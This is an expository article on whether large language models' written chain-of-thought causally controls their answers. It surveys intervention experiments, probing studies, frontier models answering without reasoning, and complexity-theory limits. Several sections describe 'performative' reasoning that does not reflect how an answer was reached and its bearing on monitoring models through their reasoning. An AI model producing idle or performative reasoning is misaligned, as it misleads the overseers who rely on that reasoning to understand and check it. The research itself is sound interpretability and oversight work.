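# Accurate answers and causally idle reasoning in large language models

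## Written reasoning, answers and what counts as a cause

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Current models often write several lines or pages of working before answering a question. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. A plainer name is written reasoning, which covers any text the model produces between the question and its final answer. Models usually get more questions right when they write reasoning first, and the text tends to read like a record of how the model reached its answer.

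Neither fact settles whether the text affects the answer. A model could compute an answer while processing the question, write out plausible reasoning, and then give the answer it would have given whatever it wrote. Written reasoning is idle when no relevant change to it would change the answer. Researchers disagree about how common idle reasoning is and whether it becomes more common as models improve. Much of the disagreement concerns experiments that interfere with the reasoning by cutting it short, planting errors in it, rewording it or bypassing it. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of how a model gets from question to answer, and a clear idea of when a manipulation is evidence about causes.

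### From question to answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step a model takes the whole sequence so far and produces one more token, which joins the end of the sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Take the sum 625126 + 542611, an example from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* The model appends a remark that it will add digit by digit, then a line for the ones place, then one for the tens place, and eventually the tokens of 1167737. It produces the answer by the same procedure as the working.

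In each step the model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, at every token position. These are not a separate memory because, as Levy and colleagues point out, the model could rebuild them exactly from the tokens at any moment. Working systems store some of them to save time, but the tokens already determine the stored values. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add one word. Any intermediate result the person will need later has to go on the board.

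It is tempting to infer that the notes must matter. But the problem stays on the board too. In the final interval the person could skip the notes and solve the problem again from the top, provided that ten seconds is long enough. A model is in the same position, because the question is still part of its input when it produces the answer. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the matching formula. With Q for the question, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and without its separate term for the instruction, it reads

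P(A, C | Q) = P(C | Q) × P(A | C, Q).

The last factor makes the answer conditional on both the reasoning and the question. The equation holds for every model that works this way, including one whose answers never vary with C.

### Three arrows

A causal diagram can represent the question, the reasoning and the answer as three points joined by arrows. One arrow runs from the question to the reasoning, since a model writes different reasoning for different questions. A second may run from the reasoning to the answer, and a third from the question straight to the answer. The architecture permits all three because every token a model produces can depend on all the tokens before it. Only experiments can show which arrows matter for a given model and task.

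Bao and colleagues describe four patterns of influence among the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In a causal chain, the prompt shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In the common-cause pattern, the prompt produces both, so the reasoning explains an answer it did not help to produce. In full connection, the prompt influences both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning also influences the answer. In the pattern they call isolation, neither the prompt nor the reasoning influences the answer.

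The first variable in Bao and colleagues' scheme is the instruction around the question. They hold the question constant and either reword the instruction or add a remark that some wrong answer is correct. If the answer does not change, this shows only that the rewording or bad hint did not affect it. The question may still be driving the answer directly. They offer this as one of two explanations for the isolation pattern; the other is that the model answers at random. So a "causal chain" label in their scheme does not rule out the third arrow drawn above.

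### Interventions

When a question causes both the written reasoning and the answer, the two will agree whether or not the reasoning affects the answer, so transcripts alone cannot show whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. In this sense, written reasoning controls an answer when changing the reasoning, with all else fixed, would change the answer.

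The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when one observes that X = x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x. Observing a low barometer reading makes a storm more probable, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather, because air pressure drives both the needle and the storm. Likewise, reasoning that ends in 42 nearly always precedes the answer 42, but whether the reasoning controls the answer depends on what the model would answer if someone else wrote a different last line.

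Not every deliberate change is good enough. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and they recover because receiving treatment helps them. Recovery follows the experimenter's action, and yet the drug did not cause it. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock exclude such cases with four conditions, which the encyclopedia labels M1 to M4. For reasoning and answers they come to this:

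- M1: The manipulation alone determines the reasoning, and the usual causes of the reasoning drop out.
- M2: The manipulation does not affect the answer by any route that avoids the reasoning.
- M3: The manipulation does not itself result from something that affects the answer by another route.
- M4: All other causes of the answer keep the values they had, except for any that lie on the path from the manipulation through the reasoning to the answer.

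The drug trial violates M2, and experiments on language models can violate it in much the same way. If an experimenter deletes the reasoning and also appends a demand for an immediate answer, a fall in accuracy may be due to either change. Merely asking a model to reason carelessly violates M1, because the question would still shape what the model writes. It also violates M2, because the request stays in the model's context when it answers. M3 fails if an experimenter inserts errors mostly in short pieces of reasoning and short reasoning goes with easy questions, which the model might get right without any reasoning. Choosing the cases at random removes that problem. M4 requires the same question, model and sampling settings in both runs.

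On this account, one well-conducted intervention on the reasoning that changes the answer is enough to show that the reasoning controls it. An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is idle, because a different intervention might have changed the answer. Evidence of idleness therefore has to accumulate across many kinds of intervention.

### Total, direct and actual causes

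Even within this account, "cause" covers several relations. A variable is a total cause if manipulating it changes the outcome when everything downstream is free to respond. It is a direct cause if manipulating it changes the outcome while all the other variables in the model stay fixed. A variable can be a direct cause without being a total cause when it influences the outcome by more than one route. Suppose Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ. Raising X by one unit changes Y by a + bc. If a = −6, b = 2 and c = 3, the two routes cancel and Y does not change, so X is not a total cause of Y. But if Z is held fixed, the same change in X lowers Y by 6, so X is a direct cause.

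In the graph with three points, nothing lies between the reasoning and the answer, so the direct and total effects of the reasoning as a whole are the same. They can differ once the reasoning is divided into steps. Suppose an experimenter alters step three of ten. Keeping steps four to ten unchanged tests for a direct effect on the answer, while letting the model rewrite them tests for a total effect. A wrong number in step three could easily have no direct effect, because step ten still contains the old result, but a large total effect, because the model would carry the mistake into the later steps.

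Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate direct effects for every pair of steps in a single given text. By default their method deletes one unit at a time, a unit being a piece of the question, a step of the reasoning or a part of the answer. It leaves the other units as they stand and measures how far the log probability of each later unit shifts. It then fits, for each unit t that the model wrote, an equation of the form

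log P(unit t) ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ · [question part s is present] + Σ βᵣₜ · [earlier unit r is present]

where each bracket equals 1 if the piece is there and 0 if it is gone, and the log probability is an average per token. When t belongs to the answer, the α terms estimate the arrow from the question straight to the answer and the β terms estimate the arrow from the reasoning. The method needs roughly one pass through the model per unit. The alternative is resampling, in which the model writes a new continuation after each change. This costs far more, but it lets the later steps respond and so comes closer to a total effect. A large coefficient also falls short of a changed answer: deleting a step might lower the probability of the original answer from 0.99 to 0.80, and the model would still usually give it.

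Mistaking a direct effect for a total effect can make a result look stronger than it is. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long exploratory passage, called its "thinking", then a tidier series of steps, then an answer. It scored 99.0% on products of three-digit numbers. With random content in the thinking and the steps kept constant, it scored 98.8%. With random content in the steps and the thinking kept constant, it scored 65.2%. The small drop in the first case is evidence against a direct effect of the thinking on the answer. Fu and colleagues interpret it as showing that the thinking does not cause the answer on this task, but the experiment did not measure the total effect, because keeping the steps constant blocked any influence the thinking would have had through them.

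Total and direct causes both concern what happens in general. An actual cause is what produced the outcome in one particular case. In the standard example, one gunman shoots and kills the victim, while a second holds fire but would have shot if the first had not. The victim would have died even without the first shot, but that shot still caused the death. Similarly, a model may copy its answer to a question from its written reasoning, even though it would have computed the same answer without that text. A test for this has to disable the model's ability to compute the answer unaided before varying the reasoning.

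### Better and worse handles

Philosophers of science distinguish causes by how much control they give over their effects. Stability is the extent to which a causal relation persists as background conditions change. Invariance, a related idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, also covers changes in the value of the cause itself. In the encyclopedia's example, a spring's force grows in proportion to its extension until the spring is stretched too far and breaks. A model might likewise follow its reasoning when the errors in it are small but stop once the text becomes absurd. Experimenters would then find much more control if they tested only small errors than if they tested only absurd text.

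Proportionality concerns how much detail belongs in the description of a cause. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the target was scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause, because a crimson target would also have made it peck. If a model takes its answer only from the final line of its reasoning, naming the entire reasoning as the cause includes a lot of text that made no difference.

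Specificity is the degree to which different values of a cause yield different values of its effect. A tuning dial is a much more specific cause than an on-off switch. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, applies Woodward's notion to biology, where the presence of a single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. The protein permits the growth but doesn't determine its details. Written reasoning could work the same way. If a model answered well when any text preceded its answer and badly when none did, its reasoning would be a cause of its accuracy, but nobody could steer it to a chosen answer by editing the text. So a test that deletes the text can show that it has an effect, but the text has to be altered to test how specific that effect is.

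### Accuracy and control come apart

Suppose two models write identical reasoning and give identical answers to 100 questions, 90 of them correctly. The first model copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning, while the second computes its answer from the question and is unaffected by the reasoning. A reader could not tell them apart from the transcripts. But if an experimenter replaced the reasoning for every question with reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, the first model would get 0 right and the second would still get 90.

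Weaker models can differ in the same way. Of two models that each get 40 right, one might drop to 0 after the swap and the other stay at 40. Whether accuracy is high or low, the written reasoning may control the answers completely or not at all, so accuracy and control are logically independent.

The example also shows a problem with using a fall in accuracy to measure control. Both copying models follow their text on all 100 questions, but one loses 90 points and the other 40, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. Fu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed fall by the largest possible fall, which gives both copying models a score of 100%. Counting all changed answers, right or wrong, would be more direct.

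Real models come close to the toy pair. On sums of nine-digit numbers, Fu and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 99.6% for DeepSeek-R1. With random content in the written steps, GPT-4 still scored 99.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 fell to 27.8%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-R1 still had its separate thinking passage in context, although an intact passage would presumably protect the answer if it had any effect. On three-digit multiplication, the same kind of interference cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. How much the written steps control the answer seems to depend on both the model and the task, so a single figure for each model would hide most of the variation.

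GPT-4's result on addition makes it plausible that its reasoning there was idle, but does not prove it. A model that normally used its working, but answered from the question alone when the working turned to nonsense, would produce the same figures. The toy case shows that accurate answers and idle reasoning can coexist in principle. How often they do, and whether it happens more as models become more capable, are empirical questions.

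### Three things called "the reasoning"

"The reasoning" can refer to a sequence of tokens, to the activations the model computes at those tokens' positions, or to what the text means to a reader. Levy and colleagues distinguish the first from the last by calling them "reasoning tokens" and "reasoning text", the second meaning the tokens as a person would read them in English. In their whiteboard example, the people in the room might write notes in a private shorthand that they can use but an outsider would misread.

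The experimenter can easily set the text exactly by putting any tokens after the question, then let the model continue. M1 holds completely because the model had no part in writing those tokens. The tokens determine the activations, so the experimenter has set those too.

It is harder to change only the meaning of the reasoning. If an experimenter changes the 7 in the line 6 + 1 = 7 to an 8 but later lines still use 7, the text contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction. If the experimenter rewrites the later lines to match, the passage may change in length and style. It may also become off-policy text, meaning text the model would have been unlikely to write itself. Each of these side effects gives the edit a way to affect the answer other than through meaning. The placebo problem is similar, since taking a pill can affect a patient apart from the drug in it. Paraphrasing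 has the reverse problem, because an experimenter who keeps the meaning and replaces the words will usually change the length and style too.

Philosophers have already considered causes that nobody can manipulate cleanly. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that shifted the moon, such as moving another massive body near it, might well pull on the sea too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woodward's view that the causal claim still holds, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what a clean intervention would do. No theory of language models is nearly good enough to predict the effect of changing meaning alone. Claims about the effects of meaning therefore have to rest on several imperfect manipulations, preferably ones with different side effects.

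Researchers can also change activations without changing the text. In some systems they can change only activations, because the model carries its intermediate steps as hidden states rather than words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each hidden step hₜ as a variable in a causal model and replaces it with another value, written do(hₜ ← h̃ₜ), to find out which steps the answer depends on.

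Research on written reasoning often uses two tools for studying activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, stress that a successful probe is evidence that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, activation patching replaces some activations in one run with activations saved from another. For example, researchers can put activations from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the output shifts from Berlin towards Paris, the patched activations carried information that affects the answer.

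## The view that better models depend less on what they write

GPT-4's answers to nine-digit sums survived nonsense in its working, while most of its answers to three-digit multiplications did not. A natural guess is that GPT-4 could do the sums without writing anything down. If so, other tasks should go the same way as models improve, and more of what models write should stop mattering. The argument for this has four steps:

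1. Removing the reasoning changes an answer only where the model would have answered differently without it.
2. A more capable model gets more questions right at once.
3. Reasoning seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one.
4. So, on a fixed set of questions, the share of answers that depends on the reasoning falls as models improve.

Step 1 is true by definition, and steps 2 and 3 are claims about how models behave. They establish only that reasoning could change the answer on fewer questions as models improve. A better model might still use its reasoning on more of the remaining questions.

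A little arithmetic shows when the conclusion has to hold. Let a be the no-reasoning accuracy, meaning the share of questions a model gets right when made to answer at once. Let b be its accuracy with reasoning, and D the share of questions on which its two answers differ. If every question has one right answer, the two answers can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must differ where exactly one is wrong. Therefore

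|b − a| ≤ D ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b).

If a and b are both 96%, D cannot exceed 8%. As both accuracies approach 100%, D must approach zero, whether or not step 3 is true. At lower accuracies, the inequality constrains D much less. If a is 28% and b is 43%, D could be anything from 15% to 100%. D can also be low for a very weak model, because the reasoning it writes is too poor to help. As such a model improves, D might therefore rise at first and then fall.

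This argument applies to a fixed set of questions, but people give better models harder questions. Suppose an older model can answer 60 of 100 exam questions without writing any reasoning, and a newer one can answer 95. If users then bring the newer model 100 research problems, of which it can answer only 10 without reasoning, its answers may depend on reasoning more often than the older model's did. The argument also covers only the removal of reasoning. A model that would have been right without any reasoning may still follow a wrong step that someone inserts into its reasoning, so a fall in D does not show that the reasoning has stopped affecting the answer.

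### Small and large models with the reasoning removed

The argument first appeared in the research literature as a hypothesis about model size. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggested that a larger model may already be able to predict the answer confidently, so its reasoning would have little influence. They tested a series of chat assistants of different sizes, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

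The models answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections. Three covered school science, and the others covered algebra, logic, common misconceptions, completing everyday passages, and a broad range of exam subjects. Lanham and colleagues measured a model's reliance on its reasoning by how often its answer after reasoning differed from its immediate answer, which is D in the inequality above. On seven of the eight collections, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model.

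Reliance on written reasoning rose and then fell with model size. On six tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than any smaller or larger model. Models below that size gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they were not yet capable of using it.

For the largest model, reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers on the easiest science questions and more than 60% on the algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the science questions both with and without reasoning, so the inequality limited the changes there to about 8%. On algebra, its accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with reasoning, and at those scores almost any share of answers could have changed. Critics have argued that the overall size trend reflects accuracy more than how models use their written reasoning.

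Exam questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Lanham and colleagues also set addition problems, where they could control difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the models had to write out the total themselves. For every kind of problem, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Models of any given size also did so more often on easier problems. This fits well with the argument that how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on how hard the question is for that model, and that size matters because it changes that difficulty.

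### The same questions with less knowledge

A small model and a large one differ in much more than the number of questions each can answer immediately. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead gave each model the same questions in different languages. Models learn from far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they know less when working in Yoruba. The study used four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. Half of the subjects, such as world religions, mainly required knowledge, and the other half, such as formal logic, mainly required reasoning.

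In one test, the researchers replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this shifted the probability of the model's original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among questions that a model had answered validly in both languages, the replacement changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times on knowledge subjects. On reasoning subjects, the counts were 73 and 40. The argument predicts this contrast, since a model can recall a fact in the language it knows well but has to work through a logic problem in any language.

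Only 35% of the models' Yoruba outputs were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results come from a smaller sample. Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a single language, their less confident answers relied on it no more than the others. If already knowing the answer fully explained the difference between languages, the same pattern should presumably have appeared between questions within a language.

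### When the coming answer can be detected

Removing the reasoning gives one comparison per question, whereas Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer throughout the reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an openly released reasoning model from OpenAI. The questions, each with four options, came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

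At successive points in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict which option the model would finally choose:

- A probe read the model's activations. It combined activations from all the tokens so far, because a simpler probe that read one token at a time did little better than chance.
- Forced answering closed the reasoning at that point and made the model pick a letter.
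- A reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the text so far. Its instructions were to infer the model's choice from the text without solving the question, and to give no prediction if the text did not yet favour an option.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the reader could tell from the text which answer was coming. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as the question ended, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

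On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of the probe and forced answering started much lower and rose gradually, at about the same pace as the reader's. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A large difference in slope means that the other method could detect early on what the reader could detect only later.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader: difference in slope | Forced answering and reader: difference in slope |
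|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers measure how the accuracy gap between the reader and the probe changes, not how large it is, so a reader that trailed the probe by 30 points throughout would produce a difference of zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on the hard questions is still about half its figure on the easy ones.

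The probe results alone would not show that the reasoning was idle on MMLU. That requires an intervention, which forced answering provides by cutting the reasoning short. When forced to answer after writing almost nothing, the model often gave the same answer it eventually reached, so the text that normally followed was not necessary for that answer. On GPQA-Diamond, step 2 of the argument fails for these models because they could not reach most of the answers immediately. Their accuracy under forced answering rose as they wrote more, which suggests that writing helped but doesn't show whether the text's meaning was responsible.

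Even on easy questions, some of the text reflected real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had the reader mark places where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. Per step, these were about twice as common in MMLU responses where the probe was not confident throughout as in those where it was. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. At step 38 DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Python 3 treats the expression differently, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. The study found no consistent order between such remarks and shifts in the probe, so it is unclear whether the remarks helped resolve the uncertainty.

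Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it, but only on MMLU, because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller ones. Averaged over the course of the reasoning, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for the one with 32 billion and 88% for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest model's probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Probe accuracy followed largely similar curves for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trend agrees with Lanham and colleagues' result, but the smaller models also differed from DeepSeek-R1 in their training, so size may not explain the whole trend.

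Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on hard questions, much of the text came after the answer was more or less settled.

### Frontier models answering at once

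A set of questions that is hard for one model can become easy for the next. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post of September 2026, reports how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released that month, performs when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Astra got 89% of GPQA-Diamond questions right. If reasoning does not lower that score, the inequality means that reasoning could change at most 22% of its answers. The argument therefore applies to most of Astra's answers on GPQA-Diamond, the set on which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looked most useful. Without written reasoning, Astra still solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles (number grids with arithmetic clues).

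The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a related test for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It measured the difficulty of competition maths problems by how long humans take to solve them, and estimated the difficulty at which a model gets half of them right without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI returned to the subject in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the newer figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

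AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. Even so, a remembered answer makes written reasoning unnecessary, just as a quickly computed one does, although memory will not help with new problems.

These results are strong evidence for step 2, and there is some evidence about its causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance without reasoning improves when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and also with some architecture changes. Better text prediction is a basic aim of training, so developers are likely to keep producing models that need less written reasoning for any given question.

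But testing what a model can do without reasoning doesn't show whether it uses the reasoning it writes. One example in the system card comes closer to showing this. Astra was asked a history question and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That reasoning is very unlikely to have supplied the answer, but one recall question is little evidence about harder tasks.

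A model that needs less reasoning may write less. OpenAI found that Astra tends to produce shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves it empty or nearly empty. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, went through four options three times even though its answer was already detectable. Both behaviors are ways of depending less on written reasoning, but only DeepSeek-R1's produces causally idle text.

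### Able to answer at once, yet following the text

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which every correct step is known. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Among the chat versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, accuracy without written steps on two-swap problems rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. With four or more swaps, every model that could do the task with written steps scored at chance without them. Step 2 of the argument therefore held for two swaps but not for four or more, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

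Xin also replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 chat model carried the error through to its answer 18% of the time, and the largest 99.6% of the time. Most of the problems had four or more swaps, and the model had no other way to reach the answer on those. But 300 of the 1,800 had only two, and the largest model could solve about 175 of those without writing anything. It failed to follow the planted error on about eight problems in total, so it must have followed the error on at least 165 or so that it could have solved without writing.

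On these problems the model could have produced the right answer on its own, but the written text led it to a wrong one. By contrast, the models in Resck and colleagues' study mostly kept their answer despite the planted word when they could recall the fact in English. A model that can answer at once can do so without using its written reasoning, but whether it does seems to depend on the task.

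## The view that hard problems require reasoning that does work

The models in Xin's experiment could sometimes track two swaps without writing anything, but they scored at chance with four or more. On one view, they failed because of a limit built into them. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model must write down intermediate results and use them, so it cannot answer such problems accurately while its reasoning is idle.

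### A fixed number of layers

A transformer computes its activations in layers. At each token position, the first layer works from the tokens, each later layer works from the output of the one below, and the last layer's output determines the next token. A position can also use results from earlier positions, but only those from the layer below. If the model works something out in layer 40, later positions can use it in layer 41 but not in layer 10. To make the result available to lower layers, the model has to write it as a token, which then enters at the first layer.

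A model with L layers that answers immediately can therefore carry out about L rounds of computation, each depending on the one before. A longer question gives it more positions to work on in parallel, but no more rounds. Each token of reasoning starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the results of earlier passes from the start.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. Emmons and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between reasoning as computation, which the model needs to reach its answer, and reasoning as rationalisation, which justifies an answer the model could have reached without it.

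### Composing permutations

Suppose five boxes in a row hold the letters A to E, and each instruction in a list rotates the contents of three boxes. Instruction R moves the contents of box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Instruction S does the same with boxes 3, 4 and 5. Starting from ABCDE, R gives CABDE, and S then gives CAEBD. In the opposite order, S gives ABECD, and R then gives EABCD. Because the order matters, a model cannot find the final arrangement just by counting how often each instruction occurs. But if it writes down the arrangement after every instruction, it only has to do one easy step at a time.

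Some long lists have shortcuts. If every instruction moves all five letters one box to the right, 128 instructions have the same effect as three, so the model only has to count them. Even with R and S, the model doesn't have to go through the list one instruction at a time. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A list of 128 would take 7 rounds, and a list of a million would take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though slowly, while the number of layers stays the same.

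*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of this problem with 60 possible rearrangements. Without written steps, a two-layer model tracked about the first 8 instructions, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. A four-layer model that wrote the result after each instruction was right on every list length tested, up to 128. Models trained to write only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance accuracy. A four-layer model can presumably combine two instructions in one pass, so this failure looks like a limit of the training rather than of the layers.

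### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made the argument precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. Even so, TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting.

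Merrill and Sabharwal then asked how much the class grows when the model may write t(n) tokens before answering.

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

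A finite-state machine reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can solve the box problem with one state for each of the 60 arrangements that the rotations can produce.

The lower bound behind the table is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),

where the left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right side is the set that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. To prove it, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates one step of the machine with each token, and looks back over earlier tokens to recover what the machine has stored. In the other direction, they showed that a transformer with t(n) written tokens can solve only problems that need memory of at most about t(n) + log n. That is why a few written steps add little. They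 did not identify any concrete reasoning problem on which log n steps would help.

The lower bound assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one position uses information from others) and a small change to the standard architecture. It shows only that suitable transformers exist, not that training would find them. The upper bounds do not need the architectural change, and they matter more here because the argument depends on what a model cannot do without writing.

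### The assumptions in December 2026

The pairing method shows that the box problem is in NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of depth proportional to log n can solve. It is also one of the hardest problems in that class, in the sense that if constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve everything else in NC¹. One pass therefore cannot handle lists of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but this is unproven, and *Ceiling of a Task* still listed the question as open in September 2026. Researchers lack strong lower bounds even for majority-type circuits of depth three, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026).

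AI has since settled many neighbouring questions. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*). One manuscript proves that random choices do not enlarge the class L. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other hardness results (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not depend on that hypothesis or on the P versus NP problem, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026) described as still open on December 3. Neither the result about L nor the refutation decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, but a conjecture's long survival is weaker evidence for it than it was a year ago.

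If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the argument would no longer apply to the box problem. But the hardest problems in P, such as Horn-clause satisfiability (roughly, checking whether a set of simple facts and if-then rules contains a contradiction), would still need written steps unless TC⁰ also equaled P.

One version of the argument does not rely on a conjecture. The results above allow a transformer's numerical precision to grow slightly with the length of the input. If the precision is fixed, one pass falls within AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that circuits in AC⁰ do barely better than guessing at whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. He and colleagues show that their results also hold with fixed precision.

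### From solvable problems to accurate models

A proof that one pass cannot solve every case does not rule out high accuracy with idle reasoning, because a model can fail on a few inputs and still be very accurate. He et al. close much of this gap. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of a given depth and size can reach on it. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, the ceiling for long lists of the 60 rearrangements is barely above chance (1 in 60).

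Now suppose an experimenter lets a model write its reasoning, replaces it with text that does not depend on what the model wrote, and asks for the answer. Producing the replacement and the answer takes only a constant number of passes, which together still amount to a constant-depth circuit. Accuracy after the replacement therefore cannot exceed the ceiling, and

loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with reasoning − ceiling.

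A model that gets every long list right must lose about 98 percentage points of accuracy without its reasoning. This holds however developers trained the model, and it means that a model can't combine high accuracy with idle reasoning on such a task.

He and colleagues also consider a model that solves the problem while reading it and then writes up the solution. They prove that if a constant-depth computation could produce nearly the same reasoning as the model, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by no more than the difference between the two versions of the reasoning. So when a model is accurate on long lists, later tokens in its text have to build on earlier ones, and the text cannot be a report of a solution it had already worked out.

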